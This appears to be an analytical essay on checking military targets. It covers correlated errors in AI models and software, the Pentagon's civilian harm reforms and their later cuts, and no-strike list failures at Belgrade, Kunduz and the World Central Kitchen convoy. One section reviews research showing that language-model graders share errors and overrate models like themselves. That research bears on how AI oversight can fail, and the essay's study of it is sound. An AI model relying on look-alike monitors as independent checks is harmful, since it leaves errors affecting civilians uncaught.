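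Some of the students had misunderstood the same piece of geometry, though they had shared no faulty data. To test whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle they make at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is 180 degrees or zero, and more than one student forgot the zero. The closest equivalent in targeting is two teams that make the same assumption about what a target looks like.

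Knight and Leveson warned against generalizing too far from one small program. They concluded that N-version programming might still work, though less well than the theory predicted. Some advocates of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Forty years later, a repetition of the experiment with very different programmers gave a similar result.

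In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI systems that write software. They varied the system, the underlying model and the programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200-case entry test. On a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the shared failures came from a few recurring bugs, which the researchers traced to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Changing the AI company or the programming language did not remove them.

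### Language models that make the same mistakes

Targeting staff already use language models, the kind of AI that reads and writes text. Brian Hudson, writing in Foreign Policy In Focus in 2026, reports that US forces used Anthropic's Claude with Maven to process intelligence, suggest coordinates and rank targets in Iran. A natural way to check the model's work would be to use a second model, bought from another company in the hope that it would make different mistakes. Researchers have measured how much the mistakes of different models differ.

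*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. In another set of 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent for random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did pairs of highly accurate models, even when different companies made them.

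The researchers then used some of the models to grade the others' answers. Each grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. A model that checks nominations would probably also accept mistakes it would have made as the nominator.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' actual accuracy. For example, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba marked a smaller model from the same family as 71 percent correct and a model from Meta as 67 percent correct. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, the Meta model had scored 51 percent and the smaller Alibaba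 model 41 percent.

A command could try to solve this by using many models and letting them vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Kohli used a formula from survey statistics to work out how many independent votes the panel was worth:

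effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is zero if they err independently and one if they always err together. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding any number of similar models would not raise that above 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 sentence pairs and were wrong on 9.1 percent of those, compared with about 0.02 percent expected if their errors were independent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

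Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, compared with about 0.2 in a group of weaker models, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. The researchers don't know why the stronger models' errors are more alike.

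A check may share the nominating system's errors even if it is a different type of program. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are built specifically for scoring, and found that both kinds made errors in the same places. Possible causes include shared training and unwritten scoring conventions, but the data could not distinguish between them.

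These results are good evidence that choosing a different supplier does little by itself to make a check independent. They can't show how many targeting errors a second model would share, because the models were tested on exam questions and sentence pairs rather than a target folder's mix of imagery, intercepts and old database entries.

### The claim that software cannot judge at all

Some critics make a stronger claim, that software may lack the judgment to validate targets. Viveros Álvarez, a lawyer who has served on the UN secretary-general's advisory body on AI, argues that software forecasts from past behaviour and lacks context and human logic. She concludes that it may be unable to assess, as the law of war requires, whether a force can legitimately attack a proposed target in the circumstances at the time. This objection would still apply if the check had perfect data from an entirely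 separate source.

Consulting a register of aid sites could help an automated check detect that an aid agency rents half of a warehouse. But no database could be used to determine whether the expected deaths were excessive.

Tests can show whether a check misses more of the errors it shares with the nominating system. They can't settle the claim about judgment as easily, because experienced officers disagree about the right answer in hard cases, and because Viveros Álvarez is also concerned with who is accountable for the decision. Her argument that AI systems will always be prone to failure is weaker, because people are prone to failure too. It is more useful to compare how often each fails and on which targets.

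The stronger claim weakens the case for automated validation much more than the case for automated searches, which need no legal judgment. But a person's judgment is of limited use without access to the evidence. Hudson argues in Foreign Policy In Focus that someone who sees only the final recommendation, can't inspect the data behind it and has seconds to decide does not exercise "meaningful independent judgment". A command could therefore meet the demand for a human decision without correcting any of the 30 shared errors.

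### How supporters can reply

Supporters can point out that people also share data and assumptions. Knight and Leveson's programmers were people working separately at universities on opposite sides of the country. In the example, human reviewers who consulted only the false record would clear the same 30 targets as the software.

In Kohli's rough comparison, ten human answers were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the task, while answers from nine models were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5. So people shared errors too, though fewer of them. The human figure is probably too high, because Kohli drew the answers at random from a pool of 100 and used the majority of that same pool to define the right answer. A mistake that most of the 100 people made would have counted as correct.

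A check that shares some of the nominating system's errors can still remove others. The check in the example catches 18 wrong targets that a force without one would have attacked. Ron and colleagues found a similar benefit when they combined their AI-written programs in every group of three and let each group vote. A single program failed on average in 387 of the million cases, and a group of three failed in 131. If the programs had failed independently, a group would have averaged less than one failure. Removing two-thirds of the failures is still worthwhile if it takes few resources.

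This reply works only if commanders know how much protection they have. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) suggests that they could estimate it. For panels made up of copies of the same language model, predictions of the panel's accuracy that assumed independence were typically wrong by eight or nine percentage points, but predictions that included the measured correlation were wrong by less than one. To make a similar correction, a command would need a set of targets whose true status it already knew.

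The most practical reply is to add different data. In the example, a second check with a 90 percent catch rate was almost useless because it relied on the false record. Replacing it with a check that uses other data and catches only half of all errors, including half of those from the record, would reduce the number of wrong targets cleared from 32 to 16.

Mixing different models has a similar effect but can reduce accuracy. Hossain and colleagues found that six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent votes, and that adding five smaller models, which made different errors but also more of them, raised this to 3.8. The mixed panel chose the right answer 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI alone.

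Data from different providers may still have the same origin. An allied database adds nothing if the ally copied the American entry, and a commercial map adds little if the mapmaker took its label from an old government survey. Software could help, because it can trace the origins of several hundred reports much faster than an analyst can. Intelligence agencies would first have to give each source a code that conceals the source's identity but stays the same in every report, and persuade their allies to use the same codes.

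## The view that independent checking needs separate people and data

Some critics of automated checking accept that software can help but doubt that more software makes a check independent. They want people outside the nominating team to collect information about civilians, look for reasons not to attack, and brief the commander before he decides.

A person assigned to look for innocent explanations may question an assumption that the analysts hold and that is also built into their software. But even a correct warning can help only if it reaches the commander.

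The United States made the fullest attempt to build such a check. The Pentagon began its civilian harm reforms in 2022 and dismantled many of them starting in 2025.

### The Kabul strike and confirmation bias

In 2018 Congress ordered the Pentagon to write a policy on civilian harm. Another Just Security article attributes the wider reforms of 2022 to press reports of botched air strikes in Afghanistan and Syria, and to pressure from civil society groups. The best known of these strikes was the August 2021 drone attack in Kabul, which killed ten people, seven of them children, after the crew mistook an aid worker for a suicide bomber.

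Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, attributes the error to confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. She argues that the operators took ambiguous information as proof that they had found a legitimate target, and that the same thing happened in a 2015 strike on an Afghan medical facility that killed at least 42 people. Crootof, a law professor, does not examine the surveillance evidence in this short commentary, but her explanation fits the driver's reported stop at his employer's premises, which the crew did not recognise as a sign of innocence.

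An invented example shows how strong this bias can be. A crew starts the day thinking there is a 20 percent chance that a driver is a bomber, which is odds of one to four. It then watches him make five stops, each as likely for an aid worker as for a bomber, so its estimate should stay at 20 percent. But a crew that expects a bomber may treat each stop as twice as likely for a bomber. Five stops then multiply the odds by 32, to eight to one. The crew ends the day 89 percent sure, and more hours of surveillance would make it surer still.

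A program that scored the stops using the same assumption would reach the same 89 percent. The reforms were meant to provide a list of aid agencies' premises and a colleague who would ask what an aid worker's day would look like from the air, either of which could have called that assumption into question.

### What the reforms were meant to add

The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022) set 11 objectives and 133 actions, to be finished by September 2025. It said that targeting staff had mostly studied the effects of attacks on the enemy and had devoted fewer resources to civilians.

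To fill that gap, each major command would set up a civilian environment team. In the long run, the planners wanted four specialists on each team: an intelligence analyst, an expert on the local population, a civil engineer and an urban planner. The team would use public sources, civil society groups and foreign governments as well as intelligence reports. It would also consider harm beyond the blast itself. For example, an engineer might know that a substation near a barracks powers the pumps that supply a hospital with water.

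The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), an instruction usually cited as DoDI 3000.17, made much of the plan standing policy. It made intelligence officials responsible for tracking where civilians live, how densely, and how their daily routines change during a war, and for validating this information and adding it to the military's main intelligence databases. Other officials had to keep in contact with aid organisations, partly so that they could report where their buildings and staff currently were.

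The Department of Defense would use red teams to work against confirmation bias. It described them as trained staff who examine a plan from the perspective of the enemy, civilians and others, and who can act as a "devil's advocate". The teams would work independently, sometimes as a deliberate step in the targeting cycle, and the Army would run a school to train them.

A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence would support this work by training staff, collecting lessons from past incidents and sending experts to commands that asked for help. The planners expected it to start with about 30 people and grow to between 50 and 70. The Army would also build a database of civilian harm, with a way for the public to submit reports.

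In the port-town example, where the supposed rocket store is really a furniture depot, these bodies could have supplied information that a target analyst would probably have lacked.

| Part of the reforms | What it would add | Example for the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian environment team | Where people live and work, and which services they depend on | The furniture firm's staff and opening hours |
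| Contact with aid organisations | Current locations and movements of aid workers | A relief agency's use of the loading bay |
| Challenge team | Other explanations for the same evidence, and ways to test them | The trucks may belong to a haulage firm |
| Center of Excellence and its database | Allegations, investigations and causes of harm from every command | Earlier strikes on buildings with equally old entries |

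A challenge team may work from the same folder as the nominator, without collecting any data of its own. It can then question the assumption that trucks mean rockets without learning that the army has left. A civilian environment team might learn that the army has left, but could still share the nominator's assumption about the trucks. A command would need both teams to guard against both kinds of error.

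Neither team could veto a target. The plan and the instruction left the decision with commanders and described the measures as policy that went beyond what the law of war requires.

The reforms also included software. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) describes how the Center's staff developed a layer of civilian information for the Maven Smart System. People can gather and confirm a fact once, and software can then compare it with every nomination.

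The Center also built an AI assistant. In a Scarlet Dragon exercise, it cut the time staff needed to validate civilian information by 97 percent. The Department of War does not give an error rate for validation with or without the assistant, so the time saved could come from faster searches of good sources or from less careful validation.

### What existed by early 2025

The Department of War Inspector General (2026) examined how far the Pentagon had carried out the plan. By February 2025, the inspectors judged seven of the 11 objectives mostly complete and four partly complete, although their appendix lists six as mostly complete and five as partly complete. The Pentagon had issued the instruction, founded the Center, hired staff and rewritten several manuals. The Army's school had held its first challenge-team course in 2023, and the Joint Special Operations Command had added its own training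 on cognitive bias to mission rehearsals.

But the parts that matter most for checking targets were unfinished. Commands were not yet producing intelligence that included the new civilian information, and only three of the ten could show that they had even partly included civilians in their operational plans. The Joint Staff had standardised the words analysts use for confidence, but had not set how much confidence a commander needs to identify a target. A commander told that confidence was "moderate" would have no common rule for deciding whether that was enough.

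Some delays began well before the cuts, so the reforms might have missed their deadline even with full funding. At least 14 parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people. The steering committee didn't settle who was responsible for each action until December 2024, more than two years into the plan. The inspectors said the harm database was on track for first use in October 2025, but also reported that users who tested it found it unusable.

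Central Command had gone furthest in using the new staff. According to the Department of War, it brought analysts from its challenge and civilian environment teams into the targeting process for Operation Poseidon Archer, the American strikes on the Houthis in Yemen. This was the closest the reforms came to testing the third position in practice. The public account does not include the number of nominations these analysts questioned or the number the command then dropped.

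### The reductions since 2025

In February 2025 the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the secretary of the Army each proposed closing the Center or shrinking it severely. The Army also proposed scrapping the Action Plan and DoDI 3000.17. As of April 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth had not announced a decision, but the Department of War Inspector General found that officials had acted as though he had. The steering committee stopped meeting, the Army stopped funding the database and challenge-team instructors, and commands moved staff to other work.

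The Center had about 40 people in January 2025 and nine by the end of September. The Department of War calls this a reduction of about two-thirds, but by its own figures the fall was 78 percent.

The wider cuts were deeper. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* cites unnamed sources, described as having direct knowledge, who said the Pentagon had cut several civilian harm teams by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people in all. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. The total is plausible, because Crootof reports that the Pentagon had hired about 166 people for this work, and a 90 percent cut would leave about 17. Crootof also writes that the Pentagon "shuttered" the new institutions, but the Center remained open with its nine staff.

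The remaining staff also lost influence. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that nobody from a civilian harm team reviewed the school in Minab before the American strike, partly because of the cuts and partly because of a decision not to involve the group in planning and operations. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory, so a command can keep its independent advisers and still act without consulting them.

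### What the law requires and how Congress responded

Two federal laws still applied when the inspector general reported in May 2026. The 2018 law requires a senior civilian official to develop a policy on civilian casualties and oversee compliance with it. The policy must include a way for the public to report harm and regular contact with outside organisations. The other law, part of the defence act for fiscal 2023, requires the secretary to operate the Center and lists nine purposes for it, such as training, sharing lessons and keeping records of civilian harm.

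On 29 May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the requirement to run the Center. Congress had not repealed it when the inspector general reported nearly a year later.

Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, argued that the department was complying because it had appointed the senior official and the Center still had full-time staff. The Department of War Inspector General disagreed because the official must also make sure that the department follows the policy, and the Center must be able to perform its duties. The abandoned database was supposed to serve three of the Center's nine purposes. The inspectors concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own legally required policy, which is more cautious than finding that it had broken the law.

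The inspectors recommended a plan for meeting both laws, with the necessary staff and tools. Colby said one was not needed. He said a review of the Center would finish by the end of January 2026 and a review of policy by the end of that year. The inspectors listed the recommendation as unresolved.

The Intercept (2026) reported that the Center's former chief of harm assessments called the inspectors' report a "whitewash" that played down the damage. He knew the programme well from working on it, but he also had a personal stake in its reputation.

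Lawmakers raised the findings with Army Secretary Dan Driscoll at a House Armed Services Committee hearing. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* quotes Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, telling him, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm." Smith also said the department had "completely defunded" the programme, although the Center still had some staff. Congress kept the Center open by leaving the law in place, but did not preserve its capacity to do the work.

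### Whether the reforms changed outcomes

Nobody has shown that the reforms reduced civilian deaths. The inspector general examined whether the Pentagon had completed the planned actions, but a command can write a policy or run a training course without improving its targeting.

In March 2024 GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon set performance goals and measure the plan's effects. The Pentagon did not agree. It could, for instance, have recorded how often a challenge team objected to a nomination, what happened next, and who turned out to be right. Without such records, nobody can show whether the teams worked or were a waste.

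The fall in civilian harm that CNA measured in Afghanistan came years before the Action Plan, so it does not show what the new teams could do. Crootof cites a related finding that special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. This counts against the idea that protecting civilians must make a force less effective, but it doesn't show that one change caused the other, because better intelligence could have improved both.

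Joint Staff and command officials told the Department of War Inspector General that the cuts increased the risk of civilian casualties and failed strikes. They also said that misidentified targets waste munitions and take staff away from their usual duties. These officials know the work, but this was their professional judgment, not a measured result. The Los Angeles Times reported that it was unclear whether a civilian harm review would have raised doubts about the Minab site.

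The best argument for the reforms is therefore that they addressed causes earlier investigations had found. According to GAO, the planners adopted 61 of 68 recommendations from nine studies. That makes the design reasonable, but the checks can still fail in use.

### Cost, delay and large wars

The staff probably cost little by Pentagon standards. At an invented figure of $250,000 a year each, the 166 staff would cost about $42 million, or 0.3 percent of the $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy in the 2026 defence budget. A shortage of skilled people is a more serious limit. A good civilian environment analyst could also work as an intelligence analyst, and the hiring problems suggest that there were too few candidates to fill both jobs.

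How much the advisers delay strikes depends on when they review the targets. At 30 minutes per target, one person could review 16 targets in an eight-hour day. Central Command's ten-person team could have reviewed 160 if its members did nothing else, less than half of the roughly 342 targets that US forces struck on an average day in Iran. But a command can review fixed sites before a war. Ten people could review 1,000 of them in just over six working days, while one person would need about 63.

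Separate reviewers are therefore practical for planned attacks on fixed sites but much less so for targets that appear during a battle. Software could help by sending the reviewers the hardest cases, and a command could reserve some of their time for checking a random sample of the targets the software had cleared.

Large wars are harder still. The Action Plan said it would suit high-intensity conflict as well as counterterrorism, but there was little experience to support the claim. The Pentagon commissioned a study of the problem from CNA, *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues, 2024). The Center's staff also helped with war games and exercises for the Pacific and Europe. They found that exercises commonly lacked a realistic civilian population, so officers had been practising large wars without many of the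 civilians they would need to avoid hitting.

A second study, which the Center commissioned from the Institute for Defense Analyses, concluded that a force in a large war may have to assess civilian harm across a whole area rather than strike by strike. This would save a great deal of work, but the command would learn less. It might estimate that 200 civilians died in a district without finding out that 30 of them were in a building with an outdated database entry, so the teams would have fewer known errors to learn from when they check the next list of targets.

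### Advisers who use the same databases

Assigning separate people does not make a check independent if they start from the same record. For example, a civilian environment analyst may open the port-town file, read "naval store" and look for civilians nearby, mapping every house on the street without checking what the building is.

The Action Plan increased this risk. The Department of Defense told officials to add civilian information to MIDB and MARS, the old and new databases that also hold target records. This made sense, because a targeteer is much more likely to see a warning in a system she already uses than in a separate archive. But someone then has to decide what happens when the two kinds of information conflict. If a database manager deletes the new entry for a furniture depot because it contradicts the old one for a naval store, the independent evidence disappears. To prevent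 this, the database would have to keep both entries, with their sources and dates, until a person had investigated the conflict.

Outside sources can also be wrong. During the 2025 campaign in Yemen, the Center advised Central Command on how to judge the reliability of local organisations that reported civilian harm. An organisation might repeat a rumour, or a local authority might put pressure on its staff. Such errors are less dangerous to a check if they are unrelated to the errors in the target folder, because the two accounts will then tend to disagree, and a reviewer can investigate why.

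An analyst can protect her ability to disagree with the nomination by identifying the building before she opens the target folder. She would receive only the coordinates, identify the building from recent imagery, property records and local organisations, and write down her answer before comparing it with the folder. This takes longer than confirming an existing description, and she would still need enough access to the nominator's evidence to explain any disagreement.

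## What no-strike searches find and what they miss

Human reviewers and automated checks both consult the no-strike list, so both can miss a hospital that isn't on it. A faster search would not have prevented two strikes by American forces. In 1999 they bombed an embassy that their databases still showed at an old address. In 2015 they attacked a hospital that was on the list, because the aircrew had taken off without a copy.

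### How a site gets on the list

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out the American procedure. If a relief agency opens a clinic in the port town, a military unit, an ally or another government department that learns of it should report its name, coordinates and outline and, if known, the number of staff and their working hours. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell commands to expect some of these reports by fax, phone, email or personal visit, so somebody has to type them in.

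An analyst gives the clinic a category code that describes its function. The code for a medical clinic is 43420, and the code for an embassy is 77810. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which is responsible for the MIDB, supervises the offices that approve these codes. The agency also looks for common mistakes, such as two identification numbers for one building, or coordinates that mark the middle of a city instead of the site.

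Each regional command maintains a no-strike list for its part of the world, and its commander approves it. A command can add an unconfirmed site if the site seems to be in danger. If the enemy moves into a listed clinic, normally only the commander or a designated representative can remove it from the list, but troops under fire from the building don't have to wait for its removal before firing back.

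Staff start a no-strike list by searching the MIDB for the category codes of protected sites. The search returns only places already entered under the right code. Analysts survey national capitals first, then regional capitals, and reach towns of fewer than 20,000 people last. A command that already has a target list uses it to decide where to look for protected sites first. This is a sensible way to use a small staff, but software that nominates a target every few seconds will soon propose some in districts where nobody has looked for clinics or schools.

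### How a search produces a flag or a clearance

Software searches the list by measuring the distance from the target to each site. If a site is x metres east and y metres north of the target, the distance is

d = √(x² + y²)

The software flags a protected site if its distance from the target is within the search radius. A school 96 metres east and 72 metres north of the warehouse in the port town is 120 metres away. A 150-metre search would flag it, but a 100-metre search would miss it and clear the warehouse.

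This calculation treats the school as a single point at its centre. If the record includes the building's outline, the software can measure to the nearest wall, which might be only 85 metres from the target. Small coordinate errors also matter, because changing the third decimal place of a latitude by one moves a site about 111 metres.

| What the record contains | Distance the software finds | Search radius | Result |
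|---|---|---|---|
| Correct centre point | 120 m | 150 m | Flag |
| Correct centre point | 120 m | 100 m | Clearance |
| Correct outline | 85 m | 100 m | Flag |
| Centre point 200 m too far east | 305 m | 150 m | Clearance |
| Coordinates of the town centre | 2,000 m | 500 m | Clearance |

The school is in the same place in every row. A clearance means only that the software found no record within the radius. For this reason, the Joint Chiefs of Staff encourage commands to obtain accurate outlines. They also warn that coordinates from coarser satellite images are too inaccurate for automated tools.

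### Five ways to miss a protected site

A search can miss a protected site for five reasons:

- Nobody has listed the site.
- The list gives an old address.
- The list gives the wrong coordinates.
- Somebody recorded the site in a system that the search does not cover.
- The site is on the list, but the attacking unit does not have the list.

Unlisted sites are the hardest to study because they leave no record to examine. According to a footnote in an earlier edition of the instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), commands could compile lists for countries that were not intelligence priorities, but could not count on the MIDB having the same level of detail there. Tent clinics and schools full of displaced families may also open and close faster than anyone can record them.

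Information can also fail to pass between systems. At least two programs in which analysts record remarks about imagery have historically not been connected to the official targeting database, according to the Los Angeles Times. In 2019, an analyst used one such program to note changes at the school in Minab.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. CIA director George Tenet explained the error to Congress that July in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (Tenet, 1999). He said the CIA had meant to propose the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency as a target. It had the street address but not the coordinates, and none of the three maps it consulted marked the building. An intelligence officer estimated the position with a land navigation technique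 that gives only approximate results, and mistakenly picked the embassy, about 300 metres from the headquarters.

Staff then searched several databases for protected sites nearby. The embassy had moved in 1996, but every database that included it still showed the old address, about four miles away, so the search found no embassy near the target. A wider radius would not have helped in practice. To reach the old address, staff would have had to search about 129 square kilometres of the city, which would have flagged about 640 places at the earlier example's density of five listed sites per square kilometre.

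Reviewers also compared the coordinates in the target folder with those a mapping analyst had entered in the database. Tenet called this a "circular process", because it could not reveal a mistake in the original location. The reviewers did not know how the officer had found the building, since the folder contained no warning that the position was approximate.

Several people in the government could have corrected the error. American officials had visited the new embassy, and a 1997 intelligence report gave its address, but nobody had entered the address in the databases. Another intelligence officer remembered that the supply agency was a block away, and he phoned the task force in Naples three days beforehand. When he called again on the day of the attack, the bomber was already on its way. Officers in Europe said they had understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters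 but still belonged to the agency, and he didn't suspect that it was an embassy either.

Tenet had reason to present his own agency's mistake favourably, but his account is not flattering. He said the databases existed to catalogue targets, not places to avoid, and that managers often cut database work first when staff were short.

John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, testified at the same hearing. In *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, Hamre (1999) thought the idea behind the no-strike system was sound but judged the system inadequate because it depended on databases that nobody updated properly. He also said that the embassy was the only case, among more than 900 targets struck, in which planners had mistaken another building for a legitimate target. His review was still under way, and he did not yet know what had caused 14 other incidents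 of unintended damage.

One such error in 900 targets is a low rate, but it would produce about 14 errors among the 13,000 targets that US forces struck in Iran in 2026. This figure is only an illustration, because a rate based on a single incident is very uncertain.

### The hospital in Kunduz

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired for about 30 minutes on a trauma centre run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The attack killed 42 staff and patients, according to Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *"Mistakes" in War*. MSF had given US commanders the coordinates well before the attack, as *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016) reports, and the hospital was on the no-strike list.

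In April 2016, General Joseph Votel, the head of US Central Command, presented the findings of the military's investigation. The gunship had taken off at short notice, before anyone loaded the no-strike data into its systems. When the crew entered the coordinates of a building that the Taliban had occupied, the aircraft's system pointed to an open field. The crew then searched nearby for a building that matched the ground troops' description and chose the hospital, which was about 400 metres from the right building.

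The military now requires crews to have the data on board before they take off, the Press Herald reported. Crews need that data, but it would not have been enough if the software had searched only around the coordinates in the order, which pointed to an empty field. A search within 150 metres of the Taliban building would also have missed the hospital. To find it, the software would have had to check the list against the place where the crew was aiming, and check again whenever they moved their aim.

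MSF officials phoned and emailed American commanders, but the crew did not learn in time that it was firing on a hospital. The correct information was available before and during the attack, but it did not reach the people who needed it either time.

### The World Central Kitchen convoy

Aid convoys move, so the military can't protect them with a permanent entry on a no-strike list. Instead, aid organisations tell the armed forces which vehicles will travel, where and when, a process called humanitarian notification. The forces are supposed to pass this information on to any unit that might attack the convoy.

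In April 2024 Israeli forces attacked a convoy of the charity World Central Kitchen in Gaza and killed seven aid workers. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* describes the convoy as visibly marked. The charity had agreed the journey with the Israeli military in advance. The military's inquiry found that officers had wrongly believed gunmen were in the cars, and that the drone crew had not received the details of the journey.

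If a notice has to pass through four offices and each correctly forwards 95 percent of the notices it receives, only about 81 percent will reach the crew. Software could send the notice directly and warn the aid organisation if the crew's system did not acknowledge it, so that the drivers could wait. But a computer's acknowledgement would not prove that anyone had read the notice, or that an officer who thought he saw a gunman would believe it.

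### Which failures better software would have fixed

| Failure | Example | What software could do | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site never listed | A new clinic in the port town | Search other sources | A source that includes the clinic |
| Old address | The embassy in Belgrade | Flag the conflict with a newer record | The 1997 report in a searchable form |
| Wrong coordinates | A school recorded in the town centre | Flag coordinates that many sites share | An analyst to find the school |
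| Unconnected system | The 2019 remark about Minab | Search both systems | Someone to investigate the remark |
| List not delivered | The hospital in Kunduz | Load the list and check each new aimpoint | A working connection and a crew that heeds the flag |

Software is most useful when the right information already exists and only has to be moved from one system to another. Kunduz is the clearest example, because the no-strike list was correct and checking the crew's actual aimpoint against it would have flagged the hospital. Belgrade is less certain, because a program would have had to find one address in a report about something else and detect that it contradicted the database. A modern language model could probably do that if it had access to the report, but it could not flag a clinic that had never been mentioned in writing.

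### MIDB and its delayed replacement

Staff still enter much of the MIDB's data by hand, and a backlog builds up for places that have not been a priority. In the mid-2010s, some targeting data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old, a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times, and staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it. In 2017, when relations with North Korea deteriorated, the agencies began to update several thousand old target records for that country. The critical ones took more than a year, even with satellites collecting new images.

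The DIA began developing the MIDB's replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), in 2018. GAO's *Defense Intelligence* (2020) described the MIDB as "unable to meet current needs". GAO also found that the DIA had not properly planned how to work with MARS's users and data contributors, who could have helped it find faults early.

The old database is difficult to switch off because hundreds of other applications depend on its data, according to the technology site OODA Loop. Engineers have to test each connection before they move it, so they are running the two systems side by side. Defense Daily's *DIA's New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability* reported that the head of the MARS programme office expected the new system to reach full capability in early 2026, after which the DIA would retire the MIDB. But the targeting doctrine of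 April 2026 still names the MIDB as the national database for all target lists and no-strike lists.

MARS should make it easier to bring in new data and connect separate tools, which would help with remarks like the one about Minab. It won't correct the old labels by itself. If engineers copy a mistaken record from the MIDB into MARS, software will be able to retrieve that record faster and send it to more people.

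### Why one database weakens the comparison

Keeping the target list and the no-strike list in one database gives staff only one system to update and lets software easily find a building that appears on both. Commands must compare the lists whenever either one changes, and check every target against the latest no-strike list before an attack.

Comparing the target list with the no-strike list can't reveal a mistake that affected both. Suppose an analyst once miscoded a school as a naval store. The code makes the building a possible target and also keeps it out of the search for schools that produces the no-strike list, so the software finds no conflict. If a second organisation had kept its own records and coded the building as a school, the same comparison using those records would have flagged it.

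Moving the lists to separate computers would not be enough. In 1999, several military and intelligence databases listed the Chinese embassy, all at its old address.

### Data from aid groups

Aid organisations are an obvious source of no-strike entries because they know where their clinics and warehouses are and when they close them. If they could correct their entries directly, the military would have less data to enter and one fewer chance to make an error.

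Some organisations may still be reluctant to share locations. A list of every clinic in a war zone would help anyone who wanted to attack clinics, and an organisation can't control who sees the list once an army or its allies have it. Giving data to one side's targeting staff could also make the organisation look partisan and put its workers at risk. MSF shared the coordinates of its Kunduz hospital and was attacked anyway, so others may doubt that sharing is worth the danger.

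A neutral body could hold the locations and answer only whether a protected site lies within, say, 300 metres of a given point. That would keep the list from the military, but each query would reveal a possible target to that body, as it would to a public map service.

An enemy could also pose as a relief agency and register its ammunition depots as clinics. Staff could investigate a few false entries, but 200 extra flags in a day, at 30 minutes each, would take another 100 hours of work, and staff might begin to dismiss flags for real clinics. A command could require a recent photograph or a visit before accepting an entry, but this would also delay the protection of real sites.

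### Maps and imagery

In the Belgrade case, the CIA used two local commercial maps from 1989 and 1996 and an American government map from 1997, and none of them showed the embassy in the right place. Investigators later found some maps that showed it correctly, but others made after the embassy moved did not, including some by the Yugoslav government. A program that checked only one map could therefore easily have cleared the target. It would have had a better chance of catching the error if it had checked many maps and flagged the building when even one showed an embassy there.

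Such a rule would also produce more false alarms, because it would flag every building that any outdated map had mislabelled. Digital maps are easier to correct than the printed ones of 1999, but someone still has to notice the change.

New satellite images can show that soldiers have left a base or that a building is gone, but they are less useful for finding out what goes on inside an ordinary office block. Tenet said that images of the embassy showed no flags, seals or other clear markings, so an image-recognition program would have had nothing to identify it by.

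### Expiry dates for old records

Under American rules, images used for a collateral damage estimate should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 if a commander grants a waiver and intelligence shows no sign of change in the area. According to a footnote, this limit does not set a standard for refreshing the database. Staff can therefore count the houses around a target using last month's photograph while relying on a ten-year-old record to identify the target itself.

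Software could suspend any target record that nobody had confirmed in two years. A command with 20,000 target records would then have to confirm 10,000 a year, or 40 each working day. At 30 minutes each, three people could do the work. But the North Korean update took far longer than this estimate suggests, because the agencies first had to collect new evidence. A busy analyst might also renew a record by rereading the old report and changing the date, so the software should require a new source for each renewal.

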